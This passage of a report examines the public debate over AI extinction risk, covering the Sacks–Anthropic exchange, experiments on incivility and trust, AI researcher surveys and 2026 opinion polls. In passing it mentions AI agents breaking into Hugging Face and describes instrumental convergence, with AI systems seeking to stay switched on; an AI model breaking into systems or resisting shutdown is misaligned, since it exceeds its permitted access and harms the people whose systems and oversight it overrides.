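Two years later, a government official made the accusation about lobbying. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, had published an essay called *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Clark described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. The most widely quoted passage compares AI to "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". His advice was milder. He wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's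 concerns, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

On 14 October, David Sacks responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. These are claims about Anthropic's motives and its effect on state regulation, and the words "fear-mongering" and "frenzy" express contempt. Sacks didn't address whether advanced AI is unpredictable, the subject of the passage he was reacting to.

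Sacks was right that Anthropic wanted states to regulate AI. It had endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires leading developers to publish their safety plans, and the governor had signed it two weeks earlier. Separate rules in many states could also burden small companies. But SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is poorly suited to crushing start-ups. To show that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation, Sacks would have needed evidence that legislators would have done much less without the company.

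Clark was right that a company frightened by its own technology should say so, but his creature is a metaphor that readers can't check. His reply also didn't move the discussion back to AI. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that he called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. That was sensible to tell the White House but of little use to someone wondering whether to be afraid. 404 Media's headline indicates that Anthropic's later response also had to address whether its AI was "woke".

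The journalist Albergotti (2025) wrote in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that calling safety talk a mere commercial tactic is a "convenient line" for accelerationists.

The public did learn something about power from the exchange. One of the leading AI companies wanted rules that the president's AI adviser regarded as a trick, and he was willing to attack the company by name. Voters could use that information even if they learned nothing new about the technology.

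### Who loses trust?

Researchers have tested how people react to experts who argue rudely about other subjects, but not how readers react to these two disputes. In *Hot topics in science communication* (2019), König and Jucks had participants watch a scientific debate online. They introduced one speaker as either a scientist or a lobbyist, and gave him either neutral or aggressive language. When he was aggressive, people trusted him less, found his information less credible and felt they had learned less from the debate. They also trusted him less when he was introduced as a lobbyist, but found his information just as credible.

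The aggression in such experiments can be mild. In one about a health debate, the same two researchers compared the phrase "a series of methodological mistakes" with "a series of really dumb methodological mistakes". LeCun's and Ng's insults were at least as strong.

When two experts are rude to each other, both may seem less trustworthy. In *Keep Calm in Heated Debates*, Tkotz, Kienhues and colleagues (2021) gave people either an uncivil or a neutral version of an article in which two experts disagreed about a vocabulary training programme for schools. Readers of the uncivil version rated both experts lower on expertise, integrity and benevolence, but considered the research just as useful for the classroom.

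People can also lose trust in someone who receives abuse, even if that person hasn't insulted anyone. Egelhofer, Seeger and Binder, in *The effects of witnessing harassment of scientists on public perceptions of science*, showed 1,246 participants comments under the work of a male or female scientist. Those who saw uncivil, harassing comments trusted that scientist less, but didn't lose trust in scientists generally or in the scientific information. Mocking a researcher on social media for warning about AI may therefore damage her standing with people who have no other reason to doubt her.

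Together these experiments suggest that a hostile exchange about AI would reduce trust in both the attacker and the target, while leaving trust in AI researchers as a group mostly intact. But the participants were judging strangers, whereas many people who follow LeCun or Hinton already admire or dislike him. Admirers may enjoy an insult that would put off someone who had never heard of him. The results therefore apply best to newcomers who come across a quarrel by accident.

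Accusations about motives might do more damage than rudeness, since they give a reason for distrust. Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*. They ran three experiments, with 105 students, 110 people recruited online and 105 members of the Australian public. Each participant read 16 short news articles in which a scientist made a claim and a second person called the findings debatable. The researchers varied whether this critic was an expert in the field and had a vested interest, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills.

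In all three groups, people trusted the original scientist more when the critic's expertise was in another field. Among students, the effect was moderate, at 0.39 standard deviations. A critic's vested interest had a much smaller effect. Students rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 6.32 out of 10 when the critic had one and 6.05 otherwise. According to the abstract, vested interests changed the students' belief in the claims but not their trust, which doesn't match this result. The other two groups largely ignored vested interests.

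If people treat AI in the same way, Ng's employer or Anthropic's business plan may matter less to them than experts on both sides suppose. But the articles mentioned the critics' interests only in passing, whereas Sacks made Anthropic's supposed interest his main point. People may pay more attention to an accusation than to a job title. The claims were also politically neutral and unlikely to stir strong feelings. One was about how high a bird called the northern black swift flies on moonlit nights.

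### Do rude comments harden opinions?

The best-known experiment on this question is about nanotechnology. In *The “Nasty Effect”*, Anderson, Brossard and colleagues (2014) gave a representative sample of Americans a blog post about nanosilver, particles that kill bacteria but may contaminate water. KMUW (2013), a public radio station, reported that more than 1,000 people took part. Everyone read the same balanced post, but half saw polite comments under it and half saw rude ones, including one calling anyone who didn't see the benefits an idiot.

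Rude comments widened the gap in perceived risk between people who supported nanotechnology and people who didn't. They also widened the gap between more and less religious readers. This can happen without any change in the average. Suppose supporters rate the risk at 4 out of 10 after polite comments and opponents rate it at 6. If rude comments change those ratings to 3 and 7, the average is still 5, but the gap has doubled. (These numbers are invented to show what polarization means here.)

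Anderson's explanation, in UW-Madison's announcement of the study, is that people often judge an unfamiliar issue by a value they already hold, such as religious faith or respect for science. If so, rudeness may make them rely more on that value and less on the article.

*Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* (2020) was an attempt to repeat the study. Researchers at the University of Zurich surveyed 162 people and assigned each at random to read about either nanotechnology or nuclear power. They found no such effect for nanotechnology, the original subject, but they did find one for nuclear power, where it depended on what people already thought.

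The Zurich study is too small to refute the original. With only about 80 people per technology, it could easily miss a real difference between subgroups, and it could show a false one by chance. But it is still a reason not to treat the "nasty effect" as a general rule online. *More on rudeness, civility, and the care and feeding of online conversations*, a Scientific American blog post about the original study, also pointed out that many questions remained about which kinds of exchange affect which readers, and how reliably.

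The risk of extinction from AI resembles both nanosilver and nuclear power. Superintelligence is about as unfamiliar to most people as nanosilver was in 2014, but many people already support or oppose AI itself, as they do nuclear power. Either resemblance gives some reason to expect polarization. People who distrust technology companies might come away from a nasty thread more afraid, and enthusiasts less afraid. This is a guess, since nobody in either study read about AI, and the rude comments came from anonymous commenters rather than famous scientists.

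The closest evidence from a real platform is an experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues. Seeing more or fewer hostile political posts for a week only slightly changed how participants felt about the opposing party. Participants saw many posts, so a single hostile exchange about AI probably has a smaller effect.

### Why do people overestimate the hostility?

People who judge a community by its angriest posts are judging an unusual sample. *Distorting Prism of Social Media* (2021) compares real comments on social media posts with comments that a representative sample of Americans wrote about the same posts at the researchers' request. This sample included people who normally never comment. The real comments were more toxic because the people who choose to comment are not typical readers.

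A few very active people can dominate a thread. Suppose 1,000 people follow a dispute about AI. Ten of them write ten hostile replies each, forty write one civil reply each, and the rest write nothing. Of the 140 replies, 100 (71%) are hostile, though only 1% of the audience wrote them. Similarly, the 30% toxicity rate on Reddit's polarized AI boards is a share of posts, so it doesn't measure how many members write toxic posts.

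People also misread the posts they see. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, asked Twitter users how outraged they felt around the time they posted, then asked other people to judge that outrage from the posts. The observers overestimated it, and those who spent more time learning about politics on social media overestimated it more.

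In further experiments, this error distorted people's views of whole groups. When a feed contained posts whose outrage was easy to overestimate, people thought the whole network was angrier. They also thought that hostile communication was more normal there, that the groups disliked each other more, and that their views were more extreme. Goldenberg and Willer point out in *Amplification of emotion on social media* that this finding adds readers' misperception to the more familiar explanations, which concern the people who write and share angry posts.

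The 2023 quarrel about AI may have looked angrier than it was, especially to readers who saw only the joke about nuclear weapons. VentureBeat reports that Ng posted a photo of himself at Hinton's retirement party during the dispute. LeCun posted one of himself with Hinton and Bengio, as a reminder that people can disagree about important things "but still be good friends".

In their 2022 research in the United States and Denmark, Alexander Bor and Michael Bang Petersen found that people who were hostile in political discussions online were mostly hostile face to face as well. They found little support for the common theory that social media turns ordinary people hostile because they are typing to strangers they can't see. Online debate had a bad reputation largely because people saw attacks on others, not because they had suffered many themselves. One rude person on X can bother thousands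 of people, far more than in a face-to-face conversation.

*Social media users experience more political hostility* (Bor, Marie and colleagues, 2026) has since extended this work to 15,202 people in 30 countries. In every country, people who reported being hostile offline tended to report being hostile online too. The relationship was strong, with a standardized coefficient of 0.77, meaning that a person one standard deviation more hostile offline was on average 0.77 standard deviations more hostile online. People willing to take risks for status were also more hostile, with a coefficient of 0.32. The researchers were surprised to find no evidence that hostility was higher among people who more strongly disliked the other political side.

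The survey is about politics, it shows correlations, and people may not describe their own rudeness accurately. But if the pattern holds for AI, the person who writes the nastiest reply about doomers may want status and need not hold the strongest views on extinction. Readers who judge accelerationists' beliefs by that reply will then get the wrong impression.

Personality doesn't explain when hostility rises. Rasmussen and Petersen (2023), in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, found that offline events drove all the major changes in hostility on Twitter during the 2020 American election year. The most hostile and like-minded networks magnified those events, but some people who weren't usually hostile joined in. Both AI disputes happened at politically important moments, one just before the British summit and the other soon after California passed its law. Two cases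 can't establish a pattern, but it's plausible that more of these quarrels will happen around summits and new laws.

### Do moderate people leave?

The third possible effect, withdrawal, would be the most serious for public debate. It is also the hardest to measure, because people who leave usually don't announce it. If everyone with mild or mixed views stopped posting about AI risk, the two-camp picture would describe the platform more accurately but would still be wrong about the public.

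Some of the better evidence comes from surveys, cited by Egelhofer and colleagues, which found that some scientists censor themselves after being attacked online. But those scientists were the targets, and people who only watch an attack have less reason to censor themselves.

The evidence on how hostile exchanges affect readers is mostly indirect. In *Incivility makes me angrier than uncivil disagreement*, Rosenberg (2025) included news comments in a population-based survey and found that incivility increased anger and anxiety, whether or not it came with disagreement. But anxious people may leave while angry people stay to reply, so the rise in both emotions doesn't show who withdraws. The gap between real commenters and the representative sample in *Distorting Prism of Social Media* is consistent with hostility driving civil people away, but equally consistent with those people never having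 been interested in commenting.

In a Facebook experiment reported in *Civility and Trust in Social Media*, people who experienced civil exchanges became more trusting, while those who experienced uncivil ones showed no significant change. This suggests that an uncivil discussion of AI may do harm by failing to build trust that a civil one would have built, even if nobody leaves.

In the AI debate, there are only hints that hostility discourages people from speaking. The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is* reports that in October 2023 LeCun publicly asked experts who didn't believe in the extinction threat to speak up, which suggests he thought many were keeping quiet. Coxon later said that people in AI companies were more frightened in private than in public. If both are right, sceptics and worried insiders have each held back, but hostility is only one possible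 reason. Researchers may be busy, unsure of their opinions or afraid of their employers.

Researchers could investigate this with the network of about 740 accounts on X that one analyst sorted by opinion. They could check whether moderate accounts posted less about AI in the weeks after a major quarrel, using accounts at either extreme and the moderates' own posts on other subjects as comparisons. Such a study would still miss lurkers who had been about to post for the first time but changed their minds.

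### What can a public quarrel reveal?

Civility can also protect bad arguments and powerful people from criticism. If experts had avoided discussing lobbying in 2023 to stay polite, the public would have heard less about who might gain from licensing AI. An accusation of self-interest can be worth investigating even if it is rude and unproven, particularly when the accused companies hope to influence the law.

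Public pressure can also make people state their positions more precisely. After his remark about lying, LeCun conceded that some of his opponents were sincere, and he later explained which regulations he would accept. Ng complained that the people he had asked about extinction were "frustratingly vague" and that their arguments came down to "it could happen". His challenge is useful because someone who expects extinction can respond by explaining how it would happen, and readers can then judge the explanation.

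Bluntness can also expose a disagreement about words. In late 2025, LeCun called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast, and Hassabis replied on X that he was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun meant that human intelligence is more specialized than people think. Hassabis thought LeCun was confusing a general ability to learn with an ability to do everything. Observers could see that the two men were using "general" differently, which a politer conversation might have left unclear.

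But most of these benefits come from disagreement and don't require insults. In *Conflicting evidence or conflicting opinions?* (Mayweg-Paus and Jucks, 2017), 150 university students read a discussion between two experts about children's use of computers. Students judged the experts more favourably when both gave arguments for and against than when each argued for one side. Experts may therefore gain trust by admitting that the other side has a point.

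Balanced discussion may attract fewer people than harsh language does, and defenders of harsh language can reply that people can't learn from an argument they never see. But Coxon accused two companies of gambling with lives, without calling anyone stupid, and reached far more people than most quarrels do.

LeCun and Bengio had a calmer exchange in October 2023, in the comments under a Facebook post by LeCun. Bengio described his fears about misuse and loss of control. In a Business Insider article, he also said he completely agreed with LeCun that AI might reach human-level abilities within a few years to a few decades. Bengio saw this timeline as a reason to act early, because the uncertainty was too great and the stakes too high.

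## What do AI researchers think about extinction risk, and what does the public believe they think?

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and many people know the extinction debate mainly through them. But the field has many thousands of researchers, most of whom never post about the subject. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed the wider field four times since 2016. Most respondents put the risk at a few percent or more, though their estimates vary widely. The public usually hears about these results as a single number in a headline, if at all.

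### The middle answer and the average answer

In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part in their survey (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). A random subset of 1,321 answered a question about the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

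The median is the middle answer when the answers are listed in order, so a few very high answers barely change it, but they can raise the mean a lot. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 75%. (These answers are made up, but they have the same median and mean as the real ones.) The median is 5%, because the two middle answers are both 5%, and the mean is 16.2%. Without the two highest answers, the mean would be about 6% and the median would still be 5%.

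At least half of the researchers therefore put the risk at 5% or less, but the average is 16%. Most also put the risk at 5% or more, because many gave exactly 5%. In the imaginary group, six people are at or below 5% and seven are at or above it. Someone who wants to play down the risk can cite the researchers at 5% or less, and a campaigner can cite either the average or the majority at 5% or more.

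The median better describes a typical researcher. The mean is also useful, since someone who doesn't know which researchers to trust might reasonably weight them all equally. But a careless answer of 75% shifts the mean far more than a careless answer of 1%.

Journalists mostly reported the median. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Those headlines left out disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) called 5% an "average estimate", which many readers will take as the mean, though the mean was three times as high. It then asked whether 5% was good or bad. Few people would board a plane with a one in twenty chance of crashing, but a sceptic can fairly say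 that the typical researcher thinks humanity will very probably be fine.

### What changed in the newer survey

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, the month Coxon resigned. The median answer to the same question rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

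The median doubled, but this exaggerates the change in researchers' answers, since the mean rose by only about an eighth. People tend to choose round numbers, so a small shift in answers can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. For example, this can happen if 48 researchers in 100 answer 10% or more in one survey and 51 in 100 do so in the next. The two surveys also had different respondents, and the response rate fell from 15% to 10%.

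Researchers' views on what to do changed even less. 34% said a faster pace of AI progress than today's would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% said a slower pace and 29% said the current pace. The share who wanted much slower progress rose from 5% to 9%. About half of the researchers put the risk at 10% or more but only a third wanted slower progress, so some who see a serious risk evidently don't want AI to slow down.

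All these answers date from before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so they don't reflect how researchers reacted to the events of 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a later survey by the trade publication Cybernews of 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. About 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The sample is small and the questions differ from those of AI Impacts, so the survey doesn't show that researchers have become more worried.

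### Do worried researchers answer more often?

In 2023, 85% of the researchers invited to the survey did not take part. If people who fear AI are more likely to answer such surveys, the published figures will be too high.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Grace also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median estimate was the same 5%. Only about 10% of respondents said the subject was a particular interest of theirs.

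This makes it very unlikely that activists produced the result. The survey could still be biased in other ways, since researchers with no strong views who spend 15 minutes on it may differ from those who delete the email. Grace found that women took part at about two thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also took part less often, but they gave higher estimates of the risk. A 15% response rate is about normal for a survey of this size. But Grace acknowledges that her group has links with the AI safety community, so it would help if people without those links repeated the survey.

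She compares her survey with one by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was 53% larger (about 4,250 people) and had a response rate of 4%. This is probably the survey in which, according to Portfolio, only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern. That result is compatible with a median estimate of a 10% chance of extinction, because people can believe in that chance and still worry more about problems they see every day. In AI Impacts' newer survey, 83% thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

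### How the wording changes the answer

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked different random groups of AI researchers three versions of a question about extinction. In a separate question, they asked researchers to imagine machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, then assign probabilities adding up to 100% to possible long-run outcomes for humanity.

| What researchers estimated | Median | Mean |
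|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run outcome is extremely bad, "e.g. human extinction" | 5% | 9% |

Estimates of the extinction risk from losing control of AI were higher than estimates of the risk from AI advances in general. These can't both be right, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. People probably imagine the danger more vividly when the question names a cause. The 2022 survey had shown the same pattern.

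When researchers had to divide 100% among several outcomes, including good and middling futures, they gave extremely bad ones a mean probability of 9%. Seeing the alternatives listed together may have lowered that estimate.

Answers to other questions in the series show the same sensitivity. In the newer survey, Portfolio reports, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but that every *occupation* would be automatable only by 2098. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how the question was asked. Their estimates were much lower when they first saw the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so the effect on their estimates may be smaller.

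Grace calls the figures rough estimates but gives a good reason for collecting them. People had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and even inaccurate guesses disprove that. The surveys are much better evidence that many researchers worry than evidence of how large the danger is.

### Which experts?

An "AI expert" may be someone who publishes at conferences, builds models for a company, advises governments or studies catastrophes full time. The AI Impacts survey mainly reaches people who publish at conferences. It probably under-represents the companies with the most advanced models, since they now publish less in the venues where it finds participants.

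People who work on existential risk give higher estimates. Before a 2026 summit for leaders in that field, 59 attendees gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. They have thought about the question for longer than most conference authors, but many of them chose the work because they were already worried. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions a lower estimate from a forecasting tournament, which was near 3% for human extinction from AI this century. Some of the gap arises because the tournament figure doesn't include permanent disempowerment.

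IDM's headline is about another panel. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. They judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. But a loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and one very bad hurricane can cost that much. Readers who take "catastrophic" to mean extinction will badly misunderstand the result.

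Some experts refuse to give a number. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a questionnaire about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050, which the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet sent to 50 Nordic researchers and other experts in late 2026. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the risk at 60 to 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to estimate it. A survey that asks only for percentages either leaves out that third group or makes them guess.

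Self-selected audiences give different answers again. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put nearly the same question to people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median answer among 89 people was between 40 and 60%. They were asked to assume that AI companies would continue largely unimpeded, which may have raised their answers. But most of the difference from researchers' answers is probably due to who chooses to attend such a talk. People who reply to posts about extinction are self-selected in much the same way, so their replies are a poor guide to what researchers or the public think.

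### Why do researchers disagree?

Unworried researchers may not know the arguments for concern. In the survey of 111 AI experts that found two clusters of opinion, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with AI safety concepts like this. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 57% of all the experts thought so without having heard of instrumental convergence.

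Familiarity and concern may be linked because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry are more likely to look for the arguments. Worried people may also just know the vocabulary of LessWrong. A sceptic could add that believers in astrology know more astrological terms than other people do. In the Harvard audience, people who had heard more about the subject did not give significantly higher estimates before the talk than people who had heard less.

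In their study of the Lex Fridman podcast, Koçak and colleagues traced most disagreements about extinction to forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. They also compared how often speakers used each type of premise with how often opponents disagreed about it. Two language models separately broke each guest's reasoning into premises, and a third combined their results.

The guests used present facts more than any other type of premise about extinction, but they disagreed mostly about the future and about what causes what. Present facts made up 38.6% of the premises but only about half that share of the basic disagreements, and values were also a smaller share of the disagreements than of the premises. Forecasts made up 10.7% of the premises and more than twice that share of the disagreements.

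A study of transcripts could miss disagreements about values, because people often leave their values unspoken. Language models supplied 42.5% of the value premises, which speakers had left unstated, so the finding depends partly on how accurately the models inferred them. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 reasoning chains they checked. Koçak and colleagues also point to a separate project in which opposing experts argued for months and still traced their disagreement to forecasts and causes.

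If that is right, new evidence could in principle narrow the gap between a researcher who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 50%. A disagreement over whether human survival matters would be much harder to settle. Koçak and colleagues fear that public argument could turn a disagreement about forecasts into a conflict of identity and values, in which case evidence would no longer help resolve it.

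### What does the public think researchers believe?

Perceived consensus is how much people think experts agree, which may differ from how much experts actually agree. Pollsters could measure it for AI risk by asking, "Out of 100 AI researchers, how many would put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more?" They could then compare the public's guesses with the researchers' survey answers.

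Several well-known studies compare the public's opinions about AI with those of experts, but they don't measure whether people know what researchers think. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. It also cites a panel study in which the public expected less progress than experts did on 71% of forecasts.

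In the 2023 survey, about 55% of the AI researchers asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

Psychologists have studied perceived consensus mostly on climate change. In a 2015 study, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told Americans that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that humans were causing climate change, and people's estimates of the scientific consensus rose. The researchers proposed a "gateway belief model", in which a higher estimate makes people a little more convinced that climate change is real, human-made and worrying, which in turn increases their support for action.

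Dan Kahan of Yale reanalysed the data in 2017 and argued that the message had changed what people thought scientists believed, but that readers' own beliefs and support for action hardly differed from those of a control group. A 2024 experiment by Bojana Većkalov and colleagues, with more than 10,000 people in 27 countries, found that messages about the consensus corrected people's estimates of it and slightly increased belief and worry, but did not increase support for public action.

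These experiments were about climate change, and their approach is hard to apply to AI because it depends on having a consensus to report. Climate scientists agree about something that is already happening, while AI researchers are guessing about an unprecedented event, and their guesses range from almost zero to near certainty. The effect of hearing the survey result would also depend on what someone already believed. A median of 10% would reassure someone who thought most researchers expected doom and alarm someone who thought no serious researcher was worried.

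Many people hear a simplified version of the result. Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median view among researchers was something like "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The newer survey did find 10%, but its question also covered futures in which people lose power but survive. Pillay (2024) wrote in TIME that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritize AI safety research, but 70% of those surveyed in 2023 thought it deserved a higher priority.

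Asking a chatbot is a weak way to check the 10% figure from surveys of AI researchers, because the chatbot may be repeating those surveys. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. They think the models' answers probably echo their training data, including the published surveys of experts.

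### One famous researcher on each side

Journalists often quote one expert from each side of a dispute, even when almost all experts agree. Critics call this false balance. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler published experiments on how it affects readers. He told all his participants how many experts on a panel took each side of various issues, and also showed some participants comments from one expert on each side.

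People who read the two comments thought the experts agreed less. They were also worse at distinguishing issues on which the panel nearly agreed from those on which it was divided. Where there was strong agreement, they were less likely to think it was enough to guide government policy. Seeing two people disagree had these effects even though readers also had the full count.

On social media, people usually see what Hinton and LeCun think without seeing how many researchers agree with each. Hinton told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, but that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. LeCun calls such fears overblown. A user who sees one post from each might conclude that half the field expects a catastrophe and half thinks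 the idea is silly. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the views of such prominent experts spread through the media and shape wider opinion, which is plausible, though he doesn't measure the effect.

Podcasts can leave the same impression. Koçak and colleagues found that the Fridman podcast had about five pessimistic conclusions about existential risk for every four optimistic ones, which looks like an almost even split. But Fridman chose his guests because they were interesting to talk to, and he may well have preferred people with strong opinions.

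At other times a feed may show mostly one side. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists the estimates from Hubinger, Irving and Williams that circulated around the time of Coxon's resignation, all of them above 10%. The nonprofit Palisade Research then published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies, several of whom spoke openly about extinction. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade called the sample unrepresentative, because it found people through its own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) similarly describes the most alarmed voices as a small world whose premises many people dispute. These people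 may know things that conference authors don't, but viewers of the interviews aren't hearing from a cross-section of the field.

Koehler's experiments don't fit AI risk exactly. Showing one scientist from each side hides a majority of more than nine to one on climate change, but on AI it hides the people in between. In the newer survey, 49% of researchers put the risk below 10%, 25% put it between 10% and 25%, and 26% put it at 25% or higher. In 2023, 64% of researchers gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

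The claim that "experts agree that AI could kill us all" is therefore misleading. Most researchers give extinction or disempowerment some chance, but "could" covers both 1% and 90%, and people who give those two estimates agree about very little. The claim that "experts are split down the middle" is also misleading, because it suggests two camps, when how evenly the answers divide depends on the threshold chosen. Respondents divide 51 to 49 at a threshold of 10%, and 26 to 74 at 25%.

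A more accurate statement would fit in a post on X: "About half of the AI researchers who answered a 2024 survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more, and about a quarter put it at 25% or more." Even this wording omits that 90% of the researchers contacted did not reply, and that some experts think nobody can give a meaningful number.

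## Do warnings of extinction change public opinion or crowd out other concerns?

Americans heard a great deal about extinction from AI in September 2026. The Coxon thread stayed in the news for days, the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace, and 69% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the companies' appeals. Campaigners hope that such warnings will make the public take the danger seriously. Many AI ethics researchers fear that they draw attention away from discrimination, surveillance and other harms AI already causes. Both groups assume that talk of extinction strongly affects what people worry about, but the evidence for such a strong effect is limited.

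### Why 53%, 63% and 73% don't make a trend

In October 2025, 53% of respondents to a Yahoo/YouGov poll thought AI was likely to destroy humanity someday. In mid-September 2026, Politico found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that it would, and two weeks later Quinnipiac University found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. Plotted together, these figures would look like a steep rise in fear, but each poll measured something different.

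But the first poll asked how likely the outcome was, the second how great the risk was, and the third how people felt about it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might answer that it is unlikely, that it is a moderate risk, and that she is somewhat concerned. She would then count as worried in two of the three polls, even if she answered them all on the same day.

The answer options also affect the results. The 63% in Politico's poll combines three answers: 17% of respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets a low bar by measuring concern that AI "could potentially threaten" survival. In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked which dangers of AI were a "high risk", and only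 33% said this of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. If that poll were added to the chart, fear of extinction would appear to fall by more than half within weeks.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describe three more September polls, whose main findings are about harm from AI in general.

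| Poll | Dates and sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% likely |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry about this |
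| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September, 1,277 adults | AI's effect on society | 39% negative, 11% positive |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very and 35% somewhat concerned |
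| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | October 2026 | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high |

Wording has the same effect on answers about what to do. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced models and 31% wanted it to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. A campaigner for a halt and an AI company could each accurately quote one of these polls in support of their position.

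### Did opinion change in September?

Answers to the same question at different times are a better guide. Reuters/Ipsos has asked about AI's effect on society since March 2026, and the share who called it negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest so far. If both polls had 1,277 respondents, the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,277) ≈ 0.0375

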